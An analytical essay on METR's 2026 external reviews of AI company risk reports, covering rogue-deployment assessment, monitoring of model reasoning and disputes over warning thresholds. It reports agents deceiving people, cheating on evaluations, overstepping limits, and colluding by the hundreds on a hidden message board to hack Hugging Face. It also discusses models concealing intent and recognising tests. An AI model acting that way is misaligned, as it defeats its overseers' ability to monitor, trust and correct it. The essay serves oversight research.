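In May 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's separate argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion because its own tests suggested that the model lacked the ability, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any key field. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey, with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as negative. Its argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating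 it.

METR could therefore strengthen a weak argument about ability by running tests, but it had no equally good way to strengthen the sabotage report's weak argument about goals. It could only note that the released model had not yet caused serious trouble.

### The Frontier Risk Report

For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR examined companies' internal use of AI instead of a single model's release. It assessed whether agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between mid-February and mid-March could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to those models' full reasoning.

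METR assessed ability, motive and opportunity separately. It judged ability using six benchmarks, information from the companies and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. In one benchmark, they recreated complex programs without seeing the source code. The agents did significantly worse at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary, all of which a rogue deployment would need if people were looking for it.

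In assessing motive, METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks or staged demonstrations of misalignment. It relied instead on real incidents that companies had published or privately reported, and on cheating in its own tests. It rated each incident separately on how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and on how much it had done to avoid detection. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-written summary, counts 44 incidents, about 25 of them deceptive. It also reports that at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours involved cheating.

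METR also considered what the companies' training rewarded, what their own red teams had found, and which kinds of evidence were missing. It concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits, sometimes egregiously, to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

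However, METR could count only incidents that someone had caught. An agent that sought power carefully might never appear on the list, so the absence of such cases is reassuring only to the extent that the methods for catching them work.

Opportunity depended on safeguards. The most advanced models still had to reason in ordinary language to solve hard problems, so METR thought monitoring their reasoning was likely to work. The companies' systems varied in quality, but they had caught many instances of harmful behavior.

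METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Motive no longer offered much protection, since METR already considered it plausible that agents would try. METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months, so the protection from agents' limited means was temporary.

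The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some earlier agreements. But METR let any participant leave the pilot without an announcement, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Two months after the report came out, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research investigate, and they spent six days on site, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

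OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack, which lasted several days. The agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how OpenAI scored the test, more than to steal the answers. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explainer that uses METR's data, says that at least 20 agents questioned whether to take part in the attack or in other cheating. Three considered warning people, but METR found no evidence that any agent tried to.

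The behavior fits the pattern in the Frontier Risk Report of agents overreaching to complete a task. Hundreds of agents coordinated for days on something nobody had permitted, though it was not quite a rogue deployment because OpenAI had started them itself. Agents that had seemed weak at strategy and stealth alone could therefore do considerable damage together.

The incident is also evidence about detection. The agents had left a written record of their reasoning, so the investigators could study their motives in some detail without building a staged test, or honeypot, but they did so only after the attack. An evaluator who waits for real incidents gets more realistic evidence than one who relies on honeypots, but learns about some dangers only after they have done harm.

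### Anthropic's argument in August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August and contains the most detailed argument about misalignment of any of these documents. It covers models that existed by July 15, the most capable of which were Mythos 5 and an internal model known as Model 2. Anthropic defines the risk as the catastrophic harm to be expected from misaligned models after safeguards have prevented what they can. It divides misalignment into three kinds and, for each, multiplies three quantities:

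risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Known misalignment covers flaws that the company has reason to believe exist. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it would appear across a broad range of situations, and "context-dependent" if it would appear only in circumstances narrow enough for training and testing to miss. Anthropic makes these claims about the three kinds:

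| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood or expected harm | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Claims 7 and 8 fill gaps in the argument. Claim 7 is that Anthropic has thought of enough of the ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe, and Claim 8 is that the risk of someone deliberately engineering a misaligned model is low.

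Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as planning without writing the plan down or disguising what they are doing. It supports most of the other claims, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of them fail if it is wrong.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is pervasively misaligned, and that an aligned model never raises suspicion. The company will detect misalignment 95% of the time if the model is bad at concealing it, but only 20% of the time if the model is good at concealing it. If the company looks and finds nothing, the chance of misalignment falls to about 0.3% for the bad concealer, but only to about 4% for the good one.

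The same dependence affects Claim 3, for which Anthropic offers four lines of evidence. Anthropic argues that its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment each make pervasive misalignment "unlikely". It argues that its experiments with deliberately harmful training and its study of how it trained these models each make it "somewhat unlikely", and that all four together make it "very unlikely". The four can support that stronger conclusion only if they would not all fail at once. A model that was good at concealment could have deceived the alignment assessment, and earlier models could have deceived Anthropic in the same way.

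An argument about models' goals therefore relies on a claim about their abilities. The older inability argument was that models couldn't cause a catastrophe, while this one is that they couldn't keep bad goals secret. Barnes had suggested a similar approach in early 2023.

Anthropic thought its claims implied a very low risk from misalignment, but it rated the risk "low" because it had become less certain. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, notes that the previous rating was "very low". The limitations Anthropic lists include the possibilities that its models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes, and that relevant abilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow.

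In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi accepts the rating but objects to much of the reasoning. Thezvi argues that the distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment offers little comfort if the trigger is a model's confidence that nobody is testing it, or a chance to gain a great deal. Thezvi also finds Claim 6 odd, because pervasive misalignment could remain unknown only if Anthropic had failed to detect it, in which case Anthropic probably would not have contained it either. Thezvi challenges Anthropic's belief that it would notice serious misbehavior by citing the thousands of test runs in which Claude had internet access without the company's knowledge.

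In October, METR gave its own assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

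Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these gave them a lower opinion of Anthropic's monitoring than the public evidence alone would have.

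A year earlier, METR had also based its conclusion on a model's limited capabilities, but that model struggled with tasks longer than tens of minutes. By October 2026, METR had to reach the same kind of conclusion on the same basis for models whose abilities it could no longer measure well.

### A threshold that models may have crossed

The August report again rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence, because models had nearly reached the maximum score on Anthropic's best tests. According to thezvi, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8% on a measure of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers.

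METR examined this part of the report with much better access than it had for the October review. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

This is a problem for the agreement explanation, because a shared trigger is of little use if a company and an evaluator with extensive access to its data cannot agree on whether a model has reached it. Anthropic had also reworded its automated research threshold since its previous risk report. thezvi expects companies to change a threshold, or otherwise get around it, if a model crosses it without seeming dangerous. That would undermine the point of agreeing on a trigger in advance.

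Outsiders can't easily judge the dispute. METR was free to share its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. Even people who could see all the evidence therefore had to rely heavily on judgment.

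### Which explanations the assessments favor

METR's conduct since 2025 fits the sufficiency explanation fairly well. In 2022, the team said it would probably turn to alignment later, and by 2026 it was asking about models' goals as well as their abilities. It made this change as models grew capable enough for their goals to matter, without waiting for reliable alignment tests.

The prediction has not been fully tested, though, because the assessments still depended partly on what models could not do. METR first relied on Opus 4's failure at long tasks and later, more specifically, on agents' inability to hide or defend a large rogue deployment. A full test will come when METR assesses a model that it believes could do both.

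METR's treatment of alignment evidence also supports the detection explanation, at least as an account of what METR believes now. METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks, doubted Anthropic's alignment assessments and relied instead on the models' limited capabilities. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (September 2026) wrote that there were no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She also wrote that when a company reports good results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. These are her own views, not METR's, but they closely match how METR treated such benchmarks in its Frontier Risk Report.

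The British institute's July incident led to a dispute with Anthropic over whether newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

However, METR mainly distrusts tests. It gave considerable weight to other evidence of misalignment, such as real incidents and models' written reasoning, and became convinced that agents often deceive people. It also sent staff to OpenAI to study misalignment for six days, which it is unlikely to have done if it thought misalignment was undetectable. Cotra wants many more such investigations, with as much of the evidence as possible made public. Doubts expressed in 2026 also don't show that the team had them in 2022.

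Public demand and access changed during the same period, so the demand explanation remains possible. On September 30, 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, told a US Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents that policymakers needed reliable information about what AI systems had actually done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving this access to six METR staff, along with company hardware and desks, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

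METR started assessing alignment before the hearing and Amodei's commitment, so neither can have prompted this. It had been reviewing models' reasoning since its work on GPT-5 in 2025 and had started the Frontier Risk Report in February 2026. Access may have been a cause, because none of these assessments could have been as thorough without it.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that this dependence makes METR unfit to oversee the company. Gyges writes that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Some METR employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and METR shares a research center with some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors.

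METR's record partly answers this criticism. METR called Anthropic's report far from adequate and suggested that Anthropic's models had crossed a warning threshold, which a reviewer who wanted only to please the company would not have done. But in all five reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating of the risk, even when it found the supporting argument weak. Those ratings may have been right, but METR has not yet had to tell the public that a company that gives it access is wrong about the danger of its own models.
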